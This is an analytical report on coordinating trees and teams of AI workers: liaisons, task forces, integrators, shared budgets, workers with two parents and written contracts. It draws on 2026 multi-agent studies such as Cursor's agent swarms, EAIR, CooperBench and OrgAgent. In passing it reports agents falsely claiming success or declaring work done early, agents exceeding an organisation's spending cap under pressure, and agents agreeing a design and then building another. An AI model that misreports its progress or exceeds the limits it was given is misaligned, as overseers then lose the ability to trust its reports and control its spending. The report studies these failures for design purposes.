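A foreman can phone the designer, but a worker in a tree can't call a sibling that has already finished. With Ought's pointers to workers, the system can restart that sibling from its saved state and give it one more question.

Suppose the materials worker has answered, and its saved state is @2. The parent passes this pointer to the fabrication worker, who asks which alloy the plate needs. A copy of the materials worker starts from @2 and replies that plate of this thickness comes only in the harder alloy. The fabrication worker uses the reply in its estimate, and the exchange counts against the fabrication worker's budget. The materials worker's report to the parent doesn't change. The log lists the reply as an input to the estimate, so a checker can see why the hours went up.

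Shared memory is easier to set up than a frozen sibling but harder to check. In *EffGen* (2026), subagents can write their findings to a memory that their parent and siblings read, and a later subagent's instructions can refer to those findings. Any entry may have influenced any subagent that read the memory later, whereas with a frozen sibling the checker has only one question and one reply to read.

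This device is hard to reconcile with the requirement that each worker serve one party. The materials worker answered to the parent, but its copy is helping fabrication. The simplest solution is to treat the copy as a new worker that serves whoever sent the question, and to give it no way to alter the original report.

Frozen states also go out of date. If the materials and fabrication workers question each other's first answers and then both revise, each revision relies on an answer the other has dropped. Marking both workspaces as stale could start an endless series of revisions. It would be safer to allow one exchange in each direction and then leave the matter to the parent.

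The asker also has to know whom to ask. A list of the eight siblings and their subjects, at 30 tokens each, would take only 240 tokens and serve the same purpose as the designer's name on a drawing. The wording of the question matters too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that sycophancy may make an AI agent reluctant to challenge a request. "You're still assuming the old alloy, right?" might get a yes, so the fabrication worker should ask which alloy the answer assumes.

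### Liaisons and the parent's reading limit

A human liaison saves time by keeping up with two departments. A liaison in a tree can't do this without building up unrecorded state, so it has to be a fresh worker each time. It reads two siblings' reports in full, looks for places where they don't fit together, and writes the parent a short memo. For the bracket, it might report that the machining hours are based on an alloy that, according to the materials report, can't be bought in the right thickness. The liaison serves only the parent, and a checker can compare its memo with the same two reports.

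*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a similar use of memos. Its agents translate mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A scouting agent searches a library for useful results and leaves a memo. The orchestrator, which hands out the tasks, can give that memo to a later proof-writing agent as read-only background, so that agent doesn't have to repeat the search. The memo passes on knowledge instead of comparing two reports, but it is written down and its reader can't change it, as a liaison's memo requires.

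To see how much reading liaisons save the parent, suppose each of the eight children adds a 500-token summary to its 3,000-token report. The parent reads the summaries and a 200-token memo from each liaison. Each liaison uses 6,000 tokens to read two reports and 200 to write its memo, for a total of 6,200.

| Children | Liaisons | Summaries | Memos | Parent reads | Liaisons cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
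| 8 | Five linked pairs | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 31,000 |
| 8 | All 28 pairs | 4,000 | 5,600 | 9,600 | 173,600 |
| 12 | All 66 pairs | 6,000 | 13,200 | 19,200 | 409,200 |

With eight children, the parent can stay within its 12,000 tokens even if a liaison compares every pair. With twelve, the parent is overloaded again, this time by memos. For n children and a liaison for every pair, the parent reads

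500n + 200 × n(n − 1)/2 = 100n² + 400n

tokens. This comes to 11,700 for nine children and 14,000 for ten, so nine is the most that the parent can handle this way. A parent with twelve children has room for 30 memos after reading the summaries, which covers fewer than half the pairs.

The parent therefore has to choose pairs, and it may be unable to identify the ones that matter, since it already missed the link between alloy and machining hours. If it picked five of the 28 pairs at random, it would have only an 18% chance of including materials and fabrication. Covering all 28 removes the need to guess but takes 5.6 times as many liaisons and produces more false alarms. If one liaison in ten reports a conflict that isn't there, the parent will have about three false alarms to sort out.

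### Task forces and standing teams

Even with a liaison for every pair of branches, a conflict among three can go unnoticed. Suppose the shop has 100 spare machine hours and three branches each plan to use 40. Each liaison sees two plans that total 80 hours and concludes that they fit, but all three plans total 120. A task force would see all three at once.

The lowest ancestor shared by the affected branches should create the task force, because it is the lowest worker whose questions cover them all. If the bracket affects five branches, their full reports total 15,000 tokens, which is too much for one worker. The ancestor can restart each branch's worker from its saved state and ask for the parts that concern the bracket. If each worker rereads its 3,000-token report and writes an 800-token extract, the five extracts use 19,000 tokens. The task force then reads 4,000 tokens and writes a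 500-token answer, for a total of 23,500. Ten liaisons comparing the same five branches in pairs would use 62,000 tokens.

The extracts are the weak point, because a branch that doesn't realize its spare hours matter will leave them out, and the task force may not know to ask about them. Keeping the full reports behind pointers helps, because the task force can open a passage when an extract looks incomplete. With 20 affected branches, even the extracts come to 16,000 tokens, so the task force has to become a small subtree. That brings back the original difficulty, since the extracts from the three branches that need the same machine hours could end up in different parts of it.

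In a firm, a task force member can promise machine time on behalf of a department, but a worker in a tree shouldn't commit a branch that it doesn't control. The branches' common ancestor should receive the decision and send each branch a revised question, so that instructions still come through the usual channel. A task force in a tree can't drift into other problems months later, as one in a firm can, because the worker finishes when it answers.

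A standing team is harder to fit in because its main advantage is remembering earlier cases. Ought suggested a way to keep such memory visible in systems that hold a long conversation with a user. For each turn, a new computation receives the transcript so far and a written state, and returns the next message and an updated state. A standing team for the wing could work the same way, with a new worker for each case and a written state that passes between them, and the log would keep every version of that state.

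This satisfies the rule against unrecorded state, but the written state keeps growing. If each decision adds 100 tokens and the state is limited to 2,000 tokens of the worker's view, it is full after 20 decisions. Someone then has to shorten it, and may drop the reason for an old decision that still matters. The team also serves a different asker each time, so a note that helped with one case can mislead the worker on the next.

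A read-only file of past decisions would usually make a standing team unnecessary. In the Lean project, the orchestrator can attach a list of statements that earlier work has shown to be false, with counterexamples. An ancestor could similarly attach the three or four past decisions that bear on a new bracket.

### Integrators on call

A designer can have an integrator approve every answer before it reaches the parent, or call on one only when answers conflict. An integrator that approves everything would have to read 24,000 tokens from the eight children, so it has the same problem as the parent. It could read the reports a few at a time and carry notes between batches, but it would delay even the answers that don't conflict. The parent would also depend on the integrator's account of all eight reports.

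An integrator on call reads much less, but someone has to notice a conflict first. Suppose a liaison finds that materials and fabrication assume different alloys. The integrator reads both answers and the memo, then suggests either a new machining estimate or a thinner plate in the old alloy. The parent decides, and it should have pointers to the original answers because an integrator can slant a summary without meaning to.

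Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, tested a device of this kind on teams of 8 to 512 AI agents. They measured the ratio of merges, where agents combined claims (intermediate results), to expansions, where agents opened new lines of work. The ratio was 0.21 for short chains of work in small teams and 0.07 for the largest chains in teams of 512. Among the runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed.

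Their remedy forces a merge when a running deficit passes a threshold:

deficit = a × t^β − M

Here t is the number of coordination steps since the last forced merge, and M is the number of merges in that stretch, including the forced one that began it. The constants a and β come from earlier runs on similar work. If a is 1, β is 0.5 and the threshold is 3, the deficit after 16 steps and one merge is √16 − 1 = 3, so the next step triggers another merge. The system then collects the latest outputs from all active branches, combines them into one claim, and sends it to everyone working on that problem.

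This raised task success in every condition tested. The relative gain ranged from 2% for question answering by agents in a chain to 12% for planning by densely connected agents. That fits the idea that integrators help most where work branches a lot. But GPT-4o-mini was among the stronger models in the experiments, and today's much more capable models may benefit less.

The formula also triggers merges by step count, whether or not the branches disagree. Two branches could contradict each other at the second step and not merge until the seventeenth, while branches that agree would have to stop for an unnecessary merge. The device is closer to a meeting whose frequency depends on the workload than to an integrator who steps in over a particular dispute. In factored cognition, the merged claim should go only to the parent. Sending it to everyone would take up space in each worker's view and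 influence answers to unrelated questions.

### Linking managers and shared budgets

Copies of one model probably don't need money to persuade, but someone still has to add up what they spend. In *EAIR* (2026), AI agents made payments that stayed within their own approval limits but together exceeded the organization's cap in 47 of 60 episodes. All ten systems in the study had this problem. When the agents were under more pressure to perform, they made larger payments and checked the payment history less often.

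A parent in factored cognition already divides a budget among its children, which makes it a natural linking manager. *Agent Contracts* (2026) works out the details for teams of AI agents. Each worker's contract states its task, budget and success criteria, and the children's budgets can't add up to more than the parent's. The parent holds back 10–15% of its budget for unexpected needs, and unused tokens return to a common pool. A separate program halts any worker that exceeds its budget, whether or not the worker cooperates.

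In 50 trials with a three-agent research team, the system never broke the rule on the total budget. However, one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 before the program stopped it. The program can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not shorten the current one. A 15% reserve on a total budget of 100,000 tokens would not have covered the extra 16,000. Designers should therefore also cap the length of each call.

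Tight budgets may reduce quality as well as token use. In a separate test on 70 coding problems, agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens but solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for agents without limits. The difference could be due to chance, but a designer shouldn't assume that agents can use far fewer tokens without solving fewer problems.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that total spending stays within the top worker's budget if every parent's own costs plus its children's budgets don't exceed its own budget. The proof starts with the workers that have no children. Each stays within its budget, so under this rule their parents do too, and so on up to the top. A program can check all the allocations in one pass before any worker starts.

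The sum works because each worker draws its budget from one parent. If two parents share a child and each expects the other to fund it, neither counts the child's budget. If both reserve the full amount, half of what they reserve goes unused. Each parent would have to commit a stated share.

Some shared resources, such as the 100 machine hours or the factory's only vibration test machine, aren't tokens. A shared ancestor can create a linking manager to hold them. If requests are served in order, a program can subtract each grant from the balance. A worker is useful only for judging which request matters more, and it should serve the ancestor, not the branches making the requests.

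### Workers with two parents

Suppose a wing parent and a fabrication parent share a child that plans the new bracket. The wing parent wants the earliest delivery, while the fabrication parent wants the best technical quality. Ought's rule that a worker should return whatever is most helpful to its creator no longer defines the child's job. The child might follow the more forceful instruction, or write something vague enough to suit both. A checker who doesn't know which parent the child should have served can't call either answer a mistake.

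*Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) argues that this is a general drawback of matrix structures. Each new dimension gives the same roles more objectives to satisfy. The total effect of their work across these objectives grows, but some of the effects cancel each other out, so conflict rises. Conflict needn't rise if the parents have the same objectives, but then one parent would have been enough.

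*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) avoids divided responsibility in its formal model of AI teams by allowing at most one role to be accountable for the result. The software checks this limit before the team starts. Other roles can do the work, give advice or receive information. A designer could apply the same limit to a worker's two parents by making one accountable and letting the other only supply constraints.

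The earlier example with three bracket solutions shows how this repair works. Suppose the fabrication parent sets a minimum quality score of 5, which rules out the bolt-on stiffener. The child then serves only the wing parent and picks the thicker plate, which suits the schedule better than the new alloy. If the minimum were 8, only the new alloy would qualify, even though it fits the schedule very poorly. A parent can't use a constraint to specify how much delay a little more quality is worth. If no solution meets every constraint, the child should report which ones conflict instead of quietly ignoring one.

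The other repair is to have a shared ancestor decide. Both parents send it their wishes, and it gives the child a single question that specifies how to weigh quality against schedule. With equal weights, the child picks the thicker plate. The ancestor can handle trade-offs that a fixed limit can't, but each decision uses some of the tokens it can read, and lateral relations were meant to relieve it of this work. If eight shared children each cause one dispute, and each dispute takes 800 tokens to explain, the ancestor has to read 6,400 tokens, more than half its reading limit.

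These repairs resemble the options in *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for independent people or organizations. When such agents disagree, their principals can reach an agreement, apply a policy they settled in advance, or go to an arbiter they both accept. Constraints correspond to the second option. An arbiter is easier to arrange in a tree than between separate companies, because any two parents have a common ancestor.

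*Overlaying Governance* (2026) offers another option: a delegation that is valid only if several principals approve it. The wing and fabrication parents would both have to approve the wording of one question before the child could start. The child would get clear instructions, but either parent could block the work. Isolated parents have no easy way to negotiate, so disagreements would probably go back to the ancestor.

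For most shared work, constraints are the better default, with the ancestor as a fallback when the child reports a clash.

Double parentage also makes errors harder to trace. In an ordinary tree, a worker five levels down has one line of instruction above it. If every worker along the way has two parents, there are up to 2⁵ = 32 lines. Even if these lines run through only ten workers, two at each level, an ambiguous instruction could have arrived by any of the 32 lines.

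Longer chains are risky even with one parent. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought, similar to the one in Simon's account of employment. They argue that a wide zone lets small misunderstandings pass quickly down a chain of AI agents, so agents should be able to recognize an ambiguous request and question it. A child with two parents has more reason to question requests, since the parents' instructions may each be clear but impossible to combine.

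### A tree of tasks and a graph of claims

Even when no worker has two parents, lateral devices let a finding from one branch affect an answer in another. A log that records only who delegated to whom would not show this influence. Venkatesh and Cui kept two linked structures.

The first is a tree of subtasks. Whenever an agent delegates work, the log creates a subtask with its parent's identifier. Each subtask has one parent, so the structure stays a tree however much the agents communicate.

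The second is a graph of claims. Each claim has its own identifier and a list of the earlier claims it refers to. A revision refers to one earlier claim. A merge refers to several, which may come from different branches. The bracket's log might contain these claims:

| Claim | Subtask | Built on | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Materials | None | Plate of this thickness comes only in a harder alloy |
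| C2 | Fabrication | None | Machining takes 300 hours |
| C3 | Liaison | C1 and C2 | The 300 hours assume the old alloy |
| C4 | New fabrication estimate | C2 and C3 | Machining takes 420 hours |

All four subtasks have the same parent, so it is clear whom each worker serves. A checker who wants to know why the estimate rose to 420 hours can follow C4 back to C3, and C3 back to the materials worker's finding in C1. The graph has no loops because a claim can refer only to earlier claims.

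Factored cognition would need two changes to this log. Venkatesh and Cui also gave each claim one root, the earliest claim it descends from, and used these roots to group related claims. C3 descends from both C1 and C2, so a search by root would find it under only one of them. The checker should follow the full list of earlier claims instead. But that list contains only the claims a worker refers to. A worker could read the materials report, let it affect an estimate and never mention it. The log should therefore record everything the system showed each worker, and keep the worker's own references as a guide to what mattered most.

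### Written contracts between levels

Dan and Taliyan (2026), in *FRACTAL*, propose strict limits on what passes between levels. Their design is a tree of small AI teams with the same structure at every level. A parent gives each child a written contract that neither can change, and the child sees nothing of the discussion that produced it. For the fabrication estimate, the seven parts of a contract might be:

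- **Goal:** estimate the machining hours for the new bracket.
- **Numerical limits:** be accurate to within 10%.
- **Expiry:** answer within 15 minutes.
- **Guardrails:** assume that the shop inspects every bracket.
- **Tools:** the shop's machining tables.
- **Escalation triggers:** tell the parent if no machine in the shop can do the work.
- **Falsification clauses:** the contract no longer holds if the plate isn't the old alloy.

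Siblings never communicate. If a contract takes 300 tokens, eight children need 2,400 tokens of instructions, and the total grows with the number of children rather than the number of pairs.

Messages upward are almost as limited. A child keeps a running level of concern about its parent's assumptions and sends a signal only when the level passes a threshold. At each step,

new concern = (1 − λ) × old concern + λ × evidence

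where evidence against an assumption runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly concern responds. Dan and Taliyan illustrate this with thresholds of 0.3 for a concern and 0.6 for a breach of contract. If λ is 0.2 and the evidence is 1 at every step, concern rises through 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. The child signals a concern at the second step and a breach at the fifth.

This filters out noise, but it handles a single decisive fact poorly. If a child learns that the plate comes in a harder alloy and sees no further evidence, its concern reaches 0.20 and then fades, so the parent never hears about it. A fact named in a falsification clause should trigger a message at once.

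The fabrication worker also has no access to the materials report, so it can't detect that its contract no longer holds. One extra worker could compare each child's falsification clauses with the other children's findings. Eight clauses of 50 tokens each and eight summaries total 4,400 tokens, which fits easily in one worker's context. That worker could then report to the parent which pairs need a liaison, with far less computation than comparing all 28. It would still miss any assumption that nobody had written down.

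Dan and Taliyan acknowledge that their design loses useful discoveries that do not amount to a breach, and that it may be a poor fit for work with dense lateral coordination. They illustrate it with hypothetical cases and leave performance tests to later work. Their contracts could still be useful in a tree that allows some lateral relations, because each contract records exactly what a worker received and what would invalidate its answer.

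### Verdicts on the seven devices

Each device makes some of the five tests harder to meet than others. The integrator has two entries because its effect depends heavily on when the parent calls on it.

| Device | Main strain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | One party to serve | Use it, with one exchange in each direction |
| Liaison | Budget | Use it for pairs that are likely to conflict, or for all pairs if there are few children |
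| Task force | Fixed view | Use it when a problem affects three or more branches |
| Standing team | Unrecorded state | Replace it with a read-only file of past decisions |
| Integrator on call | Traceable influence | Use it, and keep the original answers available to the parent |
| Integrator that approves everything | Fixed view | Avoid it |
| Linking manager | Fixed view, if many branches apply | Use it for shared resources, with a program to do the arithmetic |
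| Matrix | One party to serve | Avoid it, and let the second parent supply constraints |

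## Trials of these devices in teams of AI agents

AI developers have tried several of Galbraith's devices in teams of agents. Most of these agents could work longer and read more than a bounded worker could, so the results of these trials are only a rough guide to factored cognition.

### Cursor's early designs

The largest trials come from the coding company Cursor, where Wilson Lin first asked a single agent to build a web browser. The agent lost track of the work and reported success when the browser was far from finished, so Lin tried teams of agents.

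In the first team, all the agents had the same rank. They used a shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and record their progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reported that agents held locks too long or never released them, and that 20 agents worked at the pace of two or three. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* put it at one to three. Replacing the locks with a looser system reduced the waiting. But although the agents could see each other's plans in the file, none was responsible for the whole project, and they still chose small, safe changes and left the hard parts alone.

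Lin then put one agent, the executor, in charge of the workers. In one version it planned the project, assigned tasks, checked on workers, reviewed and merged their code, and decided when to stop. It sometimes went idle, did the workers' tasks itself or declared the project complete too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once, much like an overloaded parent in factored cognition.

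The design that worked was a tree. A root planner divides the project and gives parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and departures from the plan. A planner that has finished can still receive a report and start planning again, much as a changed answer reopens a workspace in Ought's design. Cursor logged every message and command so that it could replay a run. The main difference from Ought's tree is that a Cursor worker continues until its task is done instead of stopping after 15 minutes.

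For a while, Cursor also required all finished work to pass through an integrator, an agent that checked its quality and merged it into the shared code. With hundreds of workers, the single integrator soon held everyone up. Changing its instructions didn't help, so Cursor removed it. The browser project peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. At that rate, a single integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each commit. If each check took a minute, the project would need 17 integrators running continuously.

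Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a cleanup before release. Galbraith would call this tolerance of errors slack. It suits software because compilers and tests soon reveal many of the errors. A tree that answers questions about aircraft brackets may have no such tests, so an error could reach the final answer unnoticed.

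### An agent called only for conflicts

In January, Lin thought workers could resolve conflicting changes themselves. By July, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, had found them bad at it. A worker whose change collided with another's would usually either overwrite the other change or abandon its own. Cursor's new version included three devices for handling disagreements:

- Planners record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to the document, which the compiler checks.
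- When two planners unknowingly record contradictory decisions, a reconciler merges the documents, and the references carry the result to the affected code.
- When two changes to a file collide, a neutral agent merges them on behalf of both sides.

At the same time, Cursor also built a new system for storing code, split up files that had grown too large, and used several reviewers who each saw different parts of the work. Agents kept a short guide for their successors, with a fixed line limit. The guide resembles the file of past decisions that could replace a standing team, except that Cursor's agents can rewrite it.

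To compare the old and new versions, Cursor had each rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet. Both versions were given the same models and the same amount of time, and Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old version between 11% and 77%. The new version eventually passed every test with all four sets of models. The old version also did so with Claude Fable 5 as planner, but it used 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new version.

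The two versions differed most when Grok 4.5 filled every role:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | About two hours, then paused | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

Most of the drop in conflicts came from making fewer commits. The old version made 68,000 commits in two hours, with roughly one conflict per commit. The new version worked at about a seventieth of that pace, so it would have made about 1,900 commits in four hours, with at most one conflict for every two. The slower pace could still reflect better coordination, since Lin thinks much of the old version's activity was agents getting in each other's way.

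The integrator that Cursor removed handled every commit, while the neutral agent it added handles only conflicts. In the new run, an integrator would have received a commit about every seven seconds, and the neutral agent received at most one conflict every 14 seconds. In the old run, which had a conflict for every commit, a neutral agent would have been as busy as an integrator. Calling an agent only for exceptions saves a lot of work if something else keeps exceptions rare. At Cursor, the design documents, the smaller files or the planners' instructions to keep decisions separate might have done this.

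The neutral agent also misses problems that the integrator might have caught. Two changes conflict when they affect the same part of a file, so if one file specified the harder alloy and another contained machining hours for the old one, the two would merge without conflict. Cursor's compiler can catch some such mismatches, but in a tree of written answers a liaison would have to find them.

We can't tell from these runs how much any one device helped, because Cursor made at least eight changes together and appears to have run each version only once with each set of models. Cursor was also testing its own product. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that SpaceX had recently bought Cursor's parent company, and Lin describes Grok 4.5 as one of the company's own models.

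### Direct contact between coding agents

Cursor's workers still don't talk to each other, but in November 2026 the company introduced direct contact between the coordinator agents one level above them. In *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, Khandelwal gives the example of an engineer adding customer reviews to a product page while a designer redesigns the page. Each directs a coordinator, and the two coordinators notice the overlap and arrange to build the reviews into the new design. The product announcement includes no measurements, and two experiments with direct contact had less encouraging results.

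*CooperBench* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for sending each other messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts with several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. They were more specific in successful runs, mentioning line numbers 32.6 times, compared with 22.5 in the others. This result is a reason not to judge Cursor's new version by its conflict count alone.

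Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, compiled 155 pairs of requests for changes to the same program. For example, one person might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it in descending order. Each request goes to a different agent, and the finished program has to satisfy both. In 85 of the pairs, the obvious solutions clash, although a programmer who knew about both requests could satisfy them. In the other 70, the two agents have to agree on how their parts will connect. These are the success rates with Claude Opus 4.8:

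| Arrangement | Clashing solutions | Connected parts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but some read their messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then built something else.

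Direct contact with a frozen sibling would avoid the late reading, because the worker who asks a question gets the reply before continuing. The fabrication worker could still learn about the harder alloy and use the old figure anyway, but a checker could see from the log that the worker had received the reply.

### What an integrator needs to read

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested what helps an agent combine two incompatible pieces of work. Two agents each wrote half the functions of a small program, without seeing how it was supposed to store its data. One had instructions to use lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up each item by a key, so the halves often didn't fit together. A merging agent then had to combine them using either the full specification or just the functions' names and inputs, with or without an automatic report of the conflicts.

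When the merging agent had the full specification, the merged programs passed 88.9% of their tests, about the same as programs by a single agent (88.3%). The conflict report made no difference with the minimal specification and lowered the score by 6.6 points with the full one. An integrator who deals with the bracket's alloy should therefore receive the parent's original question and targets, because a memo about the conflict may not be enough.

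An integrator in a large tree may still do worse than this merging agent. The programs were small, so an agent with the full specification could have rewritten the whole program. That would explain why the merging agent did as well as a single agent. An integrator with a fixed reading limit couldn't redo the work of two large branches.

The experiment is also relevant to shared design documents such as Cursor's. When Chacón Sartori joined the two halves without a merging agent, programs passed 25% of their tests if the agents had only the functions' names and inputs, and 58% if they had the full specification. A single agent with the full specification scored 89%, so the shared document helped a lot but left a gap of about 30 points. These agents had instructions to store data differently, so copies of one model without such instructions might clash less often.

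### A manager who can order revisions

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), an experiment at Leiden University, came closer to testing a single feature of a team's structure. Each team of five AI agents had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote business reports about gaming laptops using product specifications and customer reviews. In the hierarchical teams, the manager could reject work and order revisions, up to twice per report. In the flat teams, the manager could only comment, somewhat like an integrator without formal power. Each type of team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

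Five AI models judged the reports on a five-point scale. The flat teams scored only about 0.09 points higher on utility (d = 0.42) and writing clarity (d = 0.34), where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The power to order revisions didn't improve any measure of quality, and it raised token use by 51.5%.

The hierarchical teams' lower scores seem to come from the revisions. Their first drafts had about the same length, vocabulary and number of hedging words as the flat teams' reports. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager ordered no revisions, the hierarchical reports scored no worse than the flat ones. But managers chose which work to send back, so they may have ordered more revisions of weaker work.

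It isn't clear that people would agree with the AI judges. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 pairs, and the other in 7 of the 19 pairs where they had a preference. Some of the added hedging might also have been appropriate. A checker in factored cognition would want to know that an estimate of machining hours was uncertain, even if this made the answer less pleasant to read.

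The two kinds of manager differed in more than their power. The hierarchical manager reviewed the team's entire record after each step, while the flat manager saw only the latest piece of work and followed a fixed sequence. Reading more could have led the hierarchical manager to find more faults, important or not.

Agachan and colleagues concluded that authority improves quality when a manager can verify the work, and harms it when the manager can only offer opinions. Their results fit the claim about opinions, but they could not test the claim about verification. A manager could check the laptops' specifications, but 85 of the 86 reports stated them all correctly, so there was almost nothing to fix. They suggested a follow-up experiment in which a failed check, rather than the manager's judgment, triggers a revision. Until someone runs it, a cautious parent that sends an answer back can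 name a specific fault, such as the wrong alloy, instead of asking for a better answer.

### A company hierarchy

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found that hierarchy often helped. They organized AI agents like a company, with executives who plan the work, a middle layer that drafts and reviews an answer, and a final layer that prepares it and checks its format. In the flat version, nearly all the same roles worked as peers in one shared discussion. The table gives each model's score out of 100 in the flat version, then in the hierarchy:

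| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue: combine facts from several passages | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0: answer from a passage, or decline | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |
| MuSR: reason about a long story | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The hierarchy also used 46% to 79% fewer tokens. This may be partly because its executives could give an easy question to a single drafter, while the flat team kept all its members in the discussion.

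Much of the hierarchy's gain on SQuAD 2.0 may come from declining to answer more often. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and a system scores on those only by declining. With GPT-OSS-120B, the flat team never declined these questions, while the hierarchy declined 37% of them. If half the questions were unanswerable, this would account for about 18 of the 32 points gained. Declining is useful in factored cognition because a parent needs a signal when a child finds nothing. But a designer could perhaps get the same benefit without adding a layer of management, by telling every worker that it may decline.

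Agachan and colleagues cited OrgAgent as evidence that hierarchies do better when answers are easy to check. But the hierarchy did worse with two of the three models on MuSR, whose questions also have definite answers. OrgAgent changes the planning, the discussion and the final checks together, so we can't tell from its results which of these helped. Its final layer is a gate that every answer must pass, as at Cursor, but it handles only one answer per question, so no queue forms.

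### Reviewers with restricted views

*Artificial Organisations* describes a writing system that gives its reviewers different information. A Composer drafts a document from source material, and a Corroborator compares the draft with the sources, as a liaison might compare two reports. If the Corroborator finds an unsupported claim, the draft goes back to the Composer. Otherwise it goes to a Critic, which judges whether the argument is clear and complete. The Critic can't see the sources, because someone who knows the evidence may not notice that the draft fails to explain it. The system enforces this by giving the Critic no tool for opening the source files, instead of relying on it to follow an instruction. Factored cognition could use the same method to enforce a worker's fixed view.

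In one task, the Composer had to write a literature review but received only a list of search results. It first invented themes for papers it hadn't read, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. The Critic gave a later version that only listed the papers 28 out of 100. The Composer then refused to make up a review and proposed four alternatives, which scored 85.

The system worked on 474 tasks. The Corroborator found at least one unsupported claim in 52% of the 733 documents it reviewed. In 98 projects with complete records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts. But the system normally kept revising a document until the Critic gave it at least 85, so any score that started below 85 was almost certain to rise. Nobody independently checked whether the Corroborator's verdicts were right or whether readers would have preferred the final drafts.

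The trial also had no control group, such as a single reviewer who could see everything, and used only one family of models. The system drafted the paper about itself, under its developer's direction. The trial therefore shows that developers can build restricted views into a working system that costs only 29 cents per completed project, but not that restricted views improve the documents.

### A trial of liaisons alone

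A trial of one device should keep everything else the same. *Agents that Matter* (2026) is a useful model. In two of its arrangements, the same lead agent directs a group of workers, but in one the workers also receive each other's findings between rounds. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) shows how to control the amount of reading. In one of its arrangements, each member can read one message or transfer that allowance to someone else, so one member can read more only if others read less.

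A trial of liaisons could use problems like the cracked bracket, with six child workers, one for each stage of production. Each child writes a 3,000-token report and a 500-token summary. The parent reads the six summaries and can open the full reports, up to its limit of 12,000 tokens. In half the problems, the experimenters give one child a fact that contradicts another child's assumption, such as that the plate is available only in a harder alloy. The other half have no hidden conflict and test whether liaisons raise false alarms that spoil a correct answer.

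Six children form 15 pairs. At 6,200 tokens each, a liaison for every pair uses 93,000 tokens. Covering all the pairs means that the result won't depend on how well someone chose them. The other trees should have the same 93,000 tokens to spend in a different way:

| Tree | Use of the extra 93,000 tokens | Extra reading for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The parent asks the children more questions | Their answers, within its reading limit |
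| Review | 30 reviewers each read one report and write a 100-token memo | 3,000 tokens |
| Liaison | 15 liaisons each read two reports and write a 200-token memo | 3,000 tokens |

The review tree serves as a comparison because liaisons might help simply by giving each report another reader. In both the review and liaison trees, other workers read each report five times and the parent receives the same amount of text. If the liaison tree makes fewer errors than the review tree, the likely reason is that its workers compare reports. The system can also reuse the children's first reports in all three trees, so that none benefits from luckier first answers.

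The experimenters should measure three things:

- **Errors:** how often the parent's final answer is wrong, with separate figures for problems with and without a hidden conflict.
- **Parent load:** how many tokens the parent reads, how many follow-up questions it asks, and how often it reaches a limit before resolving a conflict.
- **Checking time:** how long a person takes to find a planted error in the log.

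To measure checking time, the experimenters can change one number in a child's report and rerun every later step. They then tell a checker that the final answer is wrong and ask them to find the step where the error began. Each checker should see only one version of a problem, because they would remember the answer from the first. Liaisons could shorten checking time, since a memo may lead the checker straight to the faulty report, or lengthen it, since 15 more workers give the checker more to read.

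If liaisons reduced the error rate from 30% to 20%, a trial with 300 problems would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 150,000 tokens per tree, including the extra 93,000, running all three versions on every problem would use 135 million tokens. *Artificial Organisations* used 222 million tokens for $149, though most came from a cache, and a stronger model could cost much more. The human checkers would probably be the main expense. Checking 40 logs from each version, at half an hour per log, would take them 60 hours.

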